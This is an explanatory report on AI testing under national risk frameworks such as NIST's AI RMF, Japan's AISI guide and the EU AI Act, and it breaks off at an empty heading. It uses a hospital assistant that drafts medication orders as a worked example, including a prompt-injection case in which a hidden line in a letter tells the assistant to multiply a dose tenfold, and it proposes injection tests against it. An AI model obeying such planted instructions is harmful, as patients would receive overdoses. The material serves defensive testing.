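# Testing AI systems for robustness, security and safety under national risk management frameworks

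## The national frameworks and what they mean by robustness, security and safety

An AI risk management framework is a published set of steps for finding, measuring and reducing the risks of an AI system. It is a national framework when a government issues or adopts it. Following these steps, an organisation works out what the system is for and whom it could hurt, tests it, decides whether to release it, and keeps checking it in use. The framework is for developers, who build a model or system, and deployers, who put it to use. One organisation can be both, such as a bank that trains a credit-scoring model and uses it on its own customers.

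The US framework is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and open to any sector.

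The drawback of that breadth is that the AI RMF contains no pass marks, meaning measurable results, fixed in advance, that a system must reach before release. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter with the definitions, leaves both the choice of metrics and "the precise threshold values" to human judgment, so an organisation that follows the AI RMF has to set its own.

### The four functions of the AI RMF

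NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. These break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and each subcategory is a short statement of an outcome, without a procedure. For instance, Measure 2.7, the main entry on security testing, states only that the organisation evaluates and documents security and resilience. NIST suggests how to do so in a separate companion, the Playbook, which is also voluntary.

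Suppose a hospital wants an assistant, built on a language model, that reads doctors' letters and drafts medication orders for a nurse to sign.

Govern concerns the hospital itself more than the assistant. The hospital writes policies, trains staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans how to retire them. Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership, not just the software team, responsible for decisions about AI risk. Govern 6.2 calls for a fallback in case a high-risk component from another company fails. Here, such components would include the language model.

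Under Map, the hospital records the assistant's purpose, setting, users and knowledge limits, and how staff will oversee its output. It estimates how likely and how large each possible harm is, and writes down its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept (Map 1.5). It then makes an initial go/no-go decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The hospital may stop there, before any test, if it finds that an ordinary dose calculator would be enough.

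Testing falls under the Measure function. NIST calls it test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and says it should happen before deployment and regularly afterwards. The hospital chooses metrics for the most serious risks first, and documents any risk it will not or cannot measure. It tests the assistant under conditions similar to those on the wards. People who did not build the assistant, or independent assessors, take part in regular assessments. The hospital reports the uncertainty in its results and, under Measure 2.13, evaluates how effective its tests were.

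The release decision falls under Manage 1.1, where the hospital determines whether the assistant achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. The hospital can mitigate each high-priority risk (make a change meant to lower it), transfer it to someone else, avoid it or accept it. It documents the residual risk, the part that no mitigation has removed, for later buyers and users. Manage also covers monitoring after release and the means to switch the assistant off.

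The condition for release and the decision to release sit in different functions. Under Measure 2.6, testers must show that the system is safe and that its residual risk stays within the tolerance set under Map 1.5. Executives then decide whether to release it under Manage 1.1. But nobody can know the residual risk until the mitigations are in place, and choosing mitigations is part of Manage. The hospital therefore has to test, mitigate and test again, rather than go through the functions once in order. NIST describes the process as iterative and says that the actions are neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence, although most users would set up Govern first and begin with Map.

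### Robustness, security and safety

NIST names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: safety; security and resilience; validity and reliability; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness. It puts robustness under validity and reliability. Its definitions of robustness, security and safety all draw on ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness from 2022.

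Robustness means that a system keeps performing at the same level "under a variety of circumstances". NIST treats generalisability as a synonym and includes uses that nobody initially anticipated. It also warns that robustness and accuracy can be in tension.

A safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Somebody has to write those conditions down before anyone can test against them.

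NIST lists security and resilience together. A secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. A resilient system can return to normal operation after something unexpected goes wrong. Security is the broader term because it also covers ways to avoid, protect against, respond to and recover from attacks. The common security concerns NIST lists are adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has altered so that the model errs), data poisoning (tampering with training data) and the theft of models or data through the system's interfaces.

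These definitions overlap, as NIST acknowledges. A robust system must maintain its performance and also act in ways that minimise harm to people in an unexpected setting, which is close to a safety requirement. Measure 2.6, which covers safety, requires metrics that reflect robustness, and robustness has no subcategory of its own. Resilience links robustness to security, since NIST extends resilience to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)" of a model.

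Misuse does not fit neatly under security. A person who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison has stolen no data and altered no model, so the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability may all be intact, but the harm to other people is still real. It is therefore more practical to count misuse under safety and to reserve "security" for deliberate attacks on a system's data, model, tools or outputs.

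The same failure can fall under robustness, security or safety. For example, a hospital's AI assistant might draft an order for 50 milligrams of a drug when the safe dose is 5, and the patient might fall ill after a nurse signs it.

- The doctor wrote "5.0", but the fax was smudged and the decimal point vanished. The assistant had learned from clean documents. This is a failure of robustness.
- Somebody hid a line of text in the letter instructing the assistant to multiply the dose by ten, and it obeyed. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, and the failure is one of security.
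- The letter was legible and genuine, but the doctor wrote 50 by mistake. The assistant copied the figure faithfully, as its designers intended, and they had given it no maximum dose to check against. This is a failure of safety in the design.

The patient suffers the same harm each time, and all three cases are unsafe on a plain reading of NIST's definition. The cause matters because it determines which test would have caught the problem. A tester who degrades scans will find the smudged decimal point but may never find the hidden instruction. A tester who only attacks the assistant could report that it resisted the attacks, even though it still copies doctors' mistakes. The remedies also differ. The first case needs better handling of poor scans, the second a barrier between data and instructions, and the third a dose limit.

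### Japan's evaluation perspectives

Other governments distinguish robustness, security and safety differently. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) publishes the *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), in English the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, for developers and providers of AI systems. The guide first appeared in September 2024, and the current version, 1.20, is dated 7 July 2026. This version covers systems built on large language models.

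The Japanese guide uses "AI safety" as an umbrella term for six key elements: human-centredness, safety in the narrow sense, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Safety in the narrow sense resembles NIST's definition and covers harm to life, body, property and the environment, but it also includes harm to the mind. AISI Japan derives ten perspectives from the six elements and gives example questions for testers under each perspective. The perspectives are harmful output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness and inclusion, high-risk or off-purpose use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability.

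AISI Japan differs most clearly from the AI RMF on robustness. It considers a system robust if its output stays stable when it receives unexpected input, such as adversarial prompts, garbled data or mistaken entries. NIST lists adversarial examples under security. AISI Japan's security perspective covers manipulation that leaks confidential information or makes the system change or stop against its operator's intentions, and it includes defences against prompt injection. AISI Japan can therefore place a hostile input under robustness or security, depending on what the input does.

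The hospital's three cases are classified differently under the Japanese guide. The smudged fax is still a robustness problem, and the doctor's slip arguably is too, because it is a mistaken entry. The hidden instruction is a security problem, though a tester could justify classifying it as an adversarial prompt. A developer who reports that a system "passed robustness testing" is therefore making a different claim in Washington than in Tokyo, and a buyer in either place would do better to ask which inputs the testers tried.

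The July 2026 revision dealt with AI agents, systems in which a language model and its surrounding software plan and carry out actions on their own. AISI Japan's staff took more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents and sorted them by component and impact. They added questions about agents to eight of the ten existing perspectives, leaving out data quality and verifiability because they found no agent-related risks for either. They also created two new perspectives, under the title "observation and control", for risks that did not fit the existing ones.

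One of these is autonomous behaviour. Testers check whether operators can observe and control actions marked in advance as high-risk, such as deleting files, gaining higher access rights or running heavy computations. The other is interaction with the external environment. Here testers check whether the agent sends harmful requests to outside systems or leaks protected information. The AI RMF has no separate heading for either, so an organisation using it would have to spread the same checks over safety, security and the monitoring of systems in production.

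### Other national frameworks

AISI Japan took its six elements from the AI Guidelines for Business, the Japanese government's broader guidance for companies. The guidelines have reached version 1.2, with nine appendices of practical examples and reference material (Minoda, 2026, *Japan's AI Guidelines for Business*). The United States also has a second, narrower framework, a voluntary one for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not published the text when CBS News reported on it that September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

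The table gives legal force and date at first issue, because several governments have revised their texts since.

| Framework | Issuer | Force at issue | Addressed to | First issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: AI RMF 1.0 | NIST | Voluntary | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | January 2023 |
| US: frontier model testing framework | White House | Voluntary | Developers of frontier models | Finalised August 2026 |
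| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business | Two ministries (economy; communications) | Voluntary | Developers, providers and business users | April 2024 |
| Japan: Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety | AISI Japan | Voluntary | Developers and providers | September 2024 |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework | National cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) | Voluntary | Developers, service providers and users | September 2024 |
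| Singapore: Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI | AI Verify Foundation and the media development authority | Voluntary | Developers, deployers and policymakers | May 2024 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | National Assembly | Binding | Businesses that develop AI or offer it in products and services | Passed December 2024 |
| UK: Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Voluntary | Developers, system operators and data custodians | January 2025 |
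| Australia: Guidance for AI Adoption | National AI Centre | Voluntary | Organisations that build or use AI | October 2025 |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Treasury Board | Binding on government | Federal departments | 2019 |
| EU: AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Binding | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors | 2024 |

Most of these texts are guidance. The European Union and South Korea passed laws, and Canada's directive binds the government's own departments but not private firms.

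### The AI RMF in late 2026

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF was still current in late 2026, with a revision under way. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House directed NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work in slides dated 27 March 2026.

As worded, the order has little to do with testing. Its clearest targets in the Core are Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and the part of Map 1.2 that calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. The entries on safety, security and the decision to proceed mention none of the three subjects. NIST may change more than the White House told it to.

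Meanwhile, NIST has been supplementing version 1.0 with other documents, including profiles, which adapt the framework to one technology or sector. It released a profile for generative AI in July 2024. For critical infrastructure, it has released only a concept note for a profile, on 7 April 2026. On its AI programme's web page, NIST also invited comments until 6 October 2026 on the "TEVV-Athlon", a draft framework for evaluating AI systems. In September 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), but this report keeps "AI".

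### How voluntary guidance gains force

No one can fine a company simply for ignoring the AI RMF, but the framework can still become binding, most directly through a purchase contract. If a customer writes a framework's requirements into the contract, a supplier that skips the required tests is in breach.

NIST is planning for this with the critical infrastructure profile. In the concept note, Sheh and Stanley (2026) expect operators of critical infrastructure to rely increasingly on AI, including in the control systems that run physical equipment. According to NIST's *Concept Note* page, operators are meant to use the profile to identify risk management practices to consider, and then to pass their requirements on to developers and others along the supply chain. An electricity company might, for example, refuse to buy a grid-control tool until the vendor produced security test results under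 Measure 2.7. The vendor's duty would be to its customer, not to NIST. The profile is not yet written, so there is evidence of how NIST intends the mechanism to work but not of how well it works.

State legislatures can give a legal advantage to companies that follow a voluntary framework. Texas did so in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025. As enacted, the law offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework.

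Courts can reach a similar result without any statute. In a negligence case, the court usually asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published framework is one piece of evidence about what careful organisations do. A developer can still lose after following the framework, or win after departing from it for good reasons. An organisation that follows the AI RMF also documents its risk tolerance, test results and residual risks, and a claimant's lawyers may later ask to see all of these records.

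NIST lets organisations choose among the AI RMF's categories and subcategories according to their resources, so two companies can both claim to follow the framework after doing very different amounts of testing. A contract or statute that only names the framework leaves the amount of testing just as open. A buyer who wants enforceable requirements has to specify the subcategories, the tests and the results needed to pass.

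## Setting the scope and the pass marks before testing

A test result means little unless someone has decided beforehand what the system is for and how much failure is acceptable. In the AI RMF, this preparation is part of the Map function, and most of the practical advice is in NIST's *Map*, the Playbook chapter on that function.

### The Map function step by step

The first step is to write down the intended use (Map 1.1). For the hospital assistant that drafts medication orders, "supports medication management" would be too vague to test. A testable description would be "drafts orders for adult inpatients from typed or handwritten letters, for a nurse to check and sign". NIST says a clear, narrow task makes benefits and risks easier to map, and suggests documenting the settings outside the intended use. The hospital might exclude children and chemotherapy.

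The AI RMF is weaker on foreseeable misuse. Commenting on the 2022 draft, UC Berkeley researchers asked NIST to make misuse a clearer part of Map 5.1, on impacts, and possibly of Map 1.1. Neither entry mentions misuse in version 1.0. The Playbook partly fills the gap by advising organisations to expect people to repurpose and misuse widely deployed tools, and to review "off-label" uses. At the hospital, the most likely misuses are tired nurses signing drafts without reading them and a junior doctor asking the assistant which drug to prescribe. Somebody might also forge a letter to obtain opioids. The hospital should record all three, because testers who are told only about the intended use will probably test only that.

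The hospital next describes the setting: the quality of its faxes, its night staffing and the pharmacy software that receives the signed orders. NIST also suggests recording any connections to outside networks or critical infrastructure, since a mistake can spread through them.

Map 4 covers third-party components. The hospital did not train the language model inside its assistant, and NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that a developer's risk metrics may not match the deployer's, and that the developer may not disclose them. For example, a vendor's score on medical exam questions is poor evidence that the model copies doses correctly. The hospital therefore records the model version, what the vendor has disclosed, and whether the vendor can change the model without notice, since earlier test results may not apply to a changed model.

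The hospital then estimates the likelihood and size of each harm (Map 5.1), drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the project. NIST defines risk as a composite of likelihood and size. Multiplying the two into a single score can mislead, because many slightly late orders could score the same as one fatal overdose. It is safer to set separate limits for the gravest harms. Some harms will be hard to measure, and NIST cautions that this does not mean the risk is either high or low.

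After listing the harms, the hospital sets its risk tolerance (Map 1.5). Existing law and sector rules take priority. Where there are none, the organisation has to define a "reasonable" tolerance itself. The Playbook suggests identifying a maximum level of risk above which the organisation will not deploy the system or will retire it early.

The first go/no-go decision comes next. According to NIST, it can reflect stakeholders' feedback but should stay independent of their financial and reputational interests, and "no-go" is an option if the risks are too difficult to map. The Playbook also asks whether a solution without AI would be more trustworthy. In its comment on the 2022 draft, the American Civil Liberties Union had asked for fuller guidance on whether to build or deploy a system at all. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Fergusson, 2023), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy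 Information Center, drew two practical rules from the Playbook: to prefer the non-AI option where it is more trustworthy, and to stop when the risk exceeds the maximum.

A "go" at this stage only means that the project is worth testing.

### From a tolerance to a pass mark

Suppose the hospital's board writes that it will accept "only a minimal risk of serious medication error". No test could show that a system fails this standard, because the board hasn't defined "minimal". A usable pass mark needs a metric, a limit, a sample and a named owner. The figures below are invented, but the steps would be the same with real ones.

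The metric could be the share of drafts containing a dose above the safe maximum for that patient, as judged by two pharmacists who did not build the assistant.

To find the limit, the board looks at how the hospital does without AI. NIST recommends a human baseline of this kind, though it admits that one is difficult to establish. Say that staff handle 100,000 orders a year and that about 20 dangerous doses reach patients. The board decides that the assistant must at least halve that number, to 10. Nurses check every draft and, in a trial on a mock ward, they catch nine dangerous drafts in ten. The limit is then:

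limit = tolerated harms ÷ (orders × share that nurses miss) = 10 ÷ (100,000 × 0.1) = 0.001

So no more than 0.1% of drafts may contain a dangerous dose.

The sample has to be large enough to detect a rate that low. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no dangerous draft in *n* letters would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at 2,995 letters. The hospital therefore needs about 3,000 letters with no dangerous drafts, or about 4,750 if it allows one. Finding none in 300 letters would rule out only rates above about 1%. At 1%, 100 dangerous doses a year would reach patients, ten times what the board said it would accept.

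The least certain number in the calculation is the nurses' catch rate. If they come to trust the assistant and stop only half of the dangerous drafts, the limit falls to 0.02% and the required sample rises to about 15,000 letters. The hospital therefore has to test the nurses together with the assistant, and repeat the trial once they are used to working with it.

The test letters also have to resemble the hospital's real ones. If a fifth of the real letters arrive as poor faxes, about a fifth of the sample should be poor faxes too. Rare but dangerous cases need a separate sample, because a random one may contain hardly any.

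The owner approves the pass mark, confirms whether the system has met it, and is the only person who may change it. In the British government's cross-departmental testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, test engineers design and run the tests, while senior responsible owners and governance boards use the evidence to decide whether to proceed. This arrangement keeps the people who most want the project to succeed from also deciding the pass mark.

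The hospital's pass marks might look like this:

| Failure | Metric | Limit | Sample | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread letter | Drafts with a dangerous dose | Below 0.1% (no failures in the sample) | 3,000 real letters, poor faxes included | Chief pharmacist |
| Hidden instruction | Drafts that follow it | None | 500 letters with instructions planted by outside testers | Head of information security |
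| Doctor's own error | Overdoses that the assistant flags | At least 99% | 1,000 letters with planted overdoses | Medical director |

The hospital should also decide in advance whether the team may fix and retest the assistant if it fails, how many times, and with which letters. If the team retests with letters it has already studied, the assistant may pass only because the team fixed its errors on those letters.

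Australian guidance uses the term "acceptance criteria", which comes from software contracts that list the conditions a product must meet before the customer accepts it. The country's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 told organisations to test against clearly defined acceptance criteria that reflect their risk and impact assessment. The term is a little broader than "pass mark" because a criterion can be either a number or a condition such as "every nurse on the ward has finished the training".

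The 2024 standard was mainly for deployers. Its first update, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and extended them to developers. Testing now falls under the fifth practice, "Test and monitor", and the Centre labels practices that are particularly relevant to developers or deployers. Organisations that wrote their criteria under the old standard can find the corresponding practices in an appendix to the longer version, the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025).

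Because the guidance includes developers, a buyer like the hospital can ask for the vendor's criteria and see whether they cover doses at all. But the guidance, like the AI RMF, leaves the organisation to set the numbers.

### Who has to test harder

Not every system needs testing as extensive as 3,000 letters and a panel of pharmacists. Under Govern 1.3 of the AI RMF, the organisation decides how much risk management a system needs, based on its own risk tolerance. Other governments decide more of this themselves, based on the computing power used to train the system, how the system is used, or both.

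South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and Article 32 covers the largest systems. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a system is covered only if it meets three conditions: its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in total, it uses cutting-edge technology, and it is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. The provider must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk management system, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

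Compute is useful as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before testing anything. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of training tokens (fragments of text), and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens. The Korean ministry's draft guidelines of September 2025 allowed for theoretical estimates like this one, as well as statistical estimates and hardware logs, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

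But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and the Korean threshold is high. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Korean figure. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticises the threshold for that reason and predicts that very few models will ever reach it. In September 2025, when the decree was still a draft, the Asia Business Daily reported that no model in the world met the standard, although the government expected some to. That report is more than a year and several model generations old, so it is poor evidence about late 2026.

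In Korea, the way an AI system is used can also trigger legal duties. The "high-impact" category covers listed fields such as healthcare, energy, transport, recruitment and loan screening. Providers must check before release whether their system qualifies, and can ask the minister to confirm. If it qualifies, they need a risk management plan, a plan for explaining the AI, measures to protect users, and human supervision. They must also keep the supporting documents for five years. The hospital assistant's vendor would probably have to meet all these requirements, regardless of the level of compute.

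Whom the Act covers is not always clear. Kim (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported on a seminar in Seoul where the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a bank that builds its own AI to screen loans. The Act applies to businesses that "provide" AI, and the bank could argue that it provides loans and merely uses AI internally. Kang said the law should rule out this argument, though she did not say it would succeed. She also found it unclear whether the high-impact category includes insurance pricing and automated investing, and how much an AI score must influence a human's decision for the system to count as high-impact. She said some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" tier for services that could harm consumers but fall outside the legal category.

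Wrongly guessing whether a system is covered has few consequences for now, because the ministry has promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a loss of life. Legislators may also change which systems are covered. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate models that threaten national security or public safety, which could bring in models below the 10^26 compute threshold. Another would classify AI that assigns work and manages staff as high-impact.

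China grades an AI system's risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where an organisation uses the system, how capable it is and how many people it reaches. The principles for grading are new in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the new version also refines the classification of risks but keeps the structure of the 2024 edition. The hospital assistant might score high for its setting and low for its scale. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about the resulting grade, which is less likely with a compute threshold, but the Chinese method can identify the risk from a small model used for dangerous work. China's numerical tests of chatbot content are a separate scheme.

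The EU AI Act also bases its scope on use, and it is the most exact of these texts about pass marks. Its high-risk category includes AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and stand-alone uses in fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. For these systems, Article 9 requires the provider to assess risks under both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the AI RMF's subcategories omit. The provider must test the system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, so it cannot choose the limit after seeing the results.

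Article 15 requires the system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use, so the hospital could compare the vendor's figure with its own limit. To be robust, the system must cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Act lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality as cybersecurity threats. It does not specify how accurate a system must be, and leaves much of that detail to technical standards.

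The dates changed mainly because those standards were late. The Act as adopted in 2024 would have applied these articles to stand-alone high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Rules for frontier models are less settled elsewhere. The US framework of August 2026 relies on a classified threshold. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), Australia plans binding safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in the country. It has yet to define which companies those are.

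### Can an organisation pass itself?

None of these texts sets an error rate for the hospital. They determine who must test and, in the EU's case, when to set the threshold, but the organisation still chooses the figure. If 0.1% had proved too hard to meet, the hospital could have written 1% and passed. Critics of the AI RMF see this freedom as its main weakness.

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC, 2023), which advised the president, said the federal government would need to define risk tolerance because the framework "does not prescribe" it. The ACLU had already argued that the profit incentive may lead an organisation to tolerate more risk than the society around it.

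NIST's definitions add to the problem. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness "to bear the risk" in pursuit of its objectives, yet it also notes that residual risk directly affects users and other people. The patient receives the overdose, though the hospital may face a lawsuit. An organisation that sets a tolerance for harm to others is not really bearing the risk, so it has an obvious reason to set that tolerance high.

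NIST replies, correctly, that acceptable risk depends heavily on context, so one limit cannot fit all uses. A failure rate of 0.1% would be excellent for a film recommender but catastrophic for a system that lands aircraft. With roughly 100,000 commercial flights a day, it would mean about 100 failed landings daily. A limit strict enough for aircraft would be needlessly strict for film recommendations.

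But the critics could accept different limits for different uses, provided somebody other than the organisation sets or approves them, as regulators already do for pesticide residues in food and emissions from cars. NIST accepts part of this when it tells organisations to follow existing sector rules first. The objection is therefore strongest where no such rules exist, as with many new uses of general-purpose chatbots. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not be "readily applicable" where people cannot yet specify a tolerance.

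The objection also applies in part to the EU, where providers choose their own thresholds and most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems check their own conformity. But a European authority can demand the file, reject the reasoning and impose a fine, whereas under the AI RMF alone nobody outside the organisation has to see the pass mark. A hospital that wants its limit to be credible could ask patient representatives and an outside pharmacist to approve it before testing, or publish it. If it published a limit of 1%, outsiders could at least ask why it is not 0.1%.

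### Late and shifting pass marks

An organisation can also set a sensible limit and then change it. An auditor can often detect the change from the records if they are dated.

A limit counts as a pass mark only if it was set before testing began. The simplest way to check this is to compare the date of the limit with the date of the first test log. The EU AI Act makes this easier for high-risk systems, because the provider must include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the responsible people, in the technical documentation and keep it for ten years.

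An oddly precise figure is another clue that a limit was set after testing. People who set limits in advance tend to choose round figures, or can show how they calculated them. If the hospital's limit is 0.23% and its measured rate is 0.2%, somebody probably chose the limit after seeing the result.

The project team can change the metric or the sample while leaving the limit unchanged. Suppose the assistant produces six dangerous drafts in 3,000 letters, and the team then redefines "dangerous" as more than five times the safe dose instead of anything above it, so that five of the six no longer count. Or the team may notice that four of the six came from handwritten letters and drop handwriting from the sample. That second change could be legitimate if the hospital also blocks the assistant from reading handwritten letters and amends the intended use under Map 1.1. If the wards keep giving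 it handwritten letters, patients are still exposed to failures that the test no longer measures.

Missing runs are harder to spot. A team that tests five versions and files only the fifth report has given itself five chances to pass. Computing bills, system logs and gaps in report numbers can reveal the other four.

Some changes to a limit are legitimate. NIST advises organisations to document how they determined their tolerance, and to review and recalibrate it as monitoring produces new information. If the hospital learns after six months that nurses catch only half of the dangerous drafts, it ought to tighten the limit to 0.02%. It may also have good reasons to relax a limit, for example if the original was miscalculated. In either case, the owner should record the old limit, the new one, the reason and the date, keep the earlier results, and have the assistant tested again on fresh letters.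 If the reason appears only after a failed test, and the change is just large enough to produce a pass, the auditor should uphold the original result.

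## Testing robustness

The hospital's pass mark of 0.1% dangerous drafts applies to letters like those its wards already receive. Robustness testing measures how well the assistant performs when the letters change, such as when a fax is faint or the hospital starts taking patients from a new district.

### What the AI RMF requires

Two entries in the AI RMF cover most of robustness testing. Under Measure 2.3, the organisation measures the system's performance and demonstrates it "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". Under Measure 2.5, it shows that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far its performance generalises beyond the conditions in which it was developed.

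NIST takes its definitions of "valid" and "reliable" from international standards. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Because both depend on the use and setting, the hospital has to run its own test.

A written statement of an AI system's limits can be short. A hospital might record that it tested its assistant on English letters about adult inpatients, that the assistant is less accurate on handwritten letters, and that nobody has tested it on letters from psychiatric clinics. A ward manager can then tell which letters not to give the assistant.

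Neither entry specifies a method, but the Australian Government's *Statement 28*, part of its technical standard for government agencies, does. Agencies must use fault injection, which means deliberately causing errors, such as a dropped connection, to see how the system responds. They must also test reliability over an extended period, with edge cases and under extreme conditions.

### The baseline test set

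The tester first needs a baseline of unaltered cases from the real setting, each with an agreed correct answer. For the hospital, these are real letters with the names removed, each paired with the order that two pharmacists consider correct.

A common mistake is to make this set tidier than the letters the assistant will receive in use. Legible letters are easier to label, so a project team may pick too many of them and never learn how the assistant handles the less legible ones. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends testing a medical documentation tool with realistic clinical notes rather than multiple-choice questions. It also recommends covering different kinds of user, including novices.

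IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Such a set would reveal frequent errors but would probably miss a dangerous dose that occurs once in a thousand drafts. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but that estimate is too low. The formula behind the hospital's pass mark gives about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would have only a 63% chance of revealing even one such failure.

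Where real data are scarce, IMDA suggests generating synthetic cases from a small set of real ones. The hospital could do this for rarely prescribed drugs, but a pharmacist should compare the synthetic letters with real ones, because they may have fewer spelling mistakes and missing details.

### Altered versions

Next, the tester copies the baseline cases and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Hospital example | Correct response |
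|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "Metfromin" for metformin | Same order |
| Rewording | "Twice a day" becomes "morning and evening" | Same order |
| Another language | The same letter in Spanish | Same order, or handover if Spanish is outside the intended use |
| Noise | A scan as blurred as the worst real faxes | Same order, or handover if illegible |
| Missing data | No body weight, where the dose depends on it | A question to the doctor |
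| Shifted population | New letters from a geriatric clinic | New answers from the pharmacists |

Someone has to check that the recorded answer is still correct for each altered letter. If a paraphrase changes "twice a day" to "every two days", the assistant will lose marks for reading the letter correctly.

Changing one thing at a time lets the tester trace a drop in performance to its cause. But a real letter can be faint, misspelt and incomplete at once, so another batch should combine several changes.

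Translating tests raises its own problems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a joint exercise in which Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea translated test sets for AI agents into their own languages. The testers also had to decide which parts of the agents' software tools to translate, such as the tools' names. At the hospital, the system would handle a Spanish letter using an English drug database, so the test should use that combination.

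### Measuring the drop

The tester runs both sets and compares them. If *A* is the share of drafts that are correct, then:

performance drop = *A*(baseline) − *A*(altered)

worst-group performance = the lowest *A*(*g*) among all groups *g*

Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 letters, then misspells the drug names and tests them again:

| Letters | Number | Correct at baseline | Correct when misspelt | Drop |
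|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 700 | 693 (99%) | 679 (97%) | 2 points |
| Faxed | 200 | 190 (95%) | 180 (90%) | 5 points |
| Handwritten | 100 | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) | 20 points |
| All | 1,000 | 973 (97.3%) | 929 (92.9%) | 4.4 points |

Performance on handwritten letters, the worst group, is 70%, but the overall drop is only 4.4 points because just a tenth of the letters are handwritten. NIST says only that accuracy measurements "may" include separate results for different segments of the data, so a team can follow the AI RMF and publish only the overall figures in the bottom row.

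The hospital should choose its groups before testing, based on the harms it has already listed. Patient age and type of letter would be obvious choices. With many small groups, one will probably look bad by chance, so the tester should collect more letters from the worst group before drawing conclusions.

The net drop can hide changes in both directions. Here 44 fewer drafts are correct, but perhaps 60 became incorrect and 16 became correct. Comparing the two versions of each letter would reveal all 60.

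*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio instead of a difference, dividing accuracy under altered conditions by baseline accuracy and capping the result at 1. The hospital's ratio would be 0.95 overall and 0.78 for handwritten letters. A ratio makes systems with different baselines easier to compare, but it doesn't show the baseline. A system that gets half its letters right under both conditions scores 1, so a report should also give both accuracies.

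### Beyond the system's knowledge

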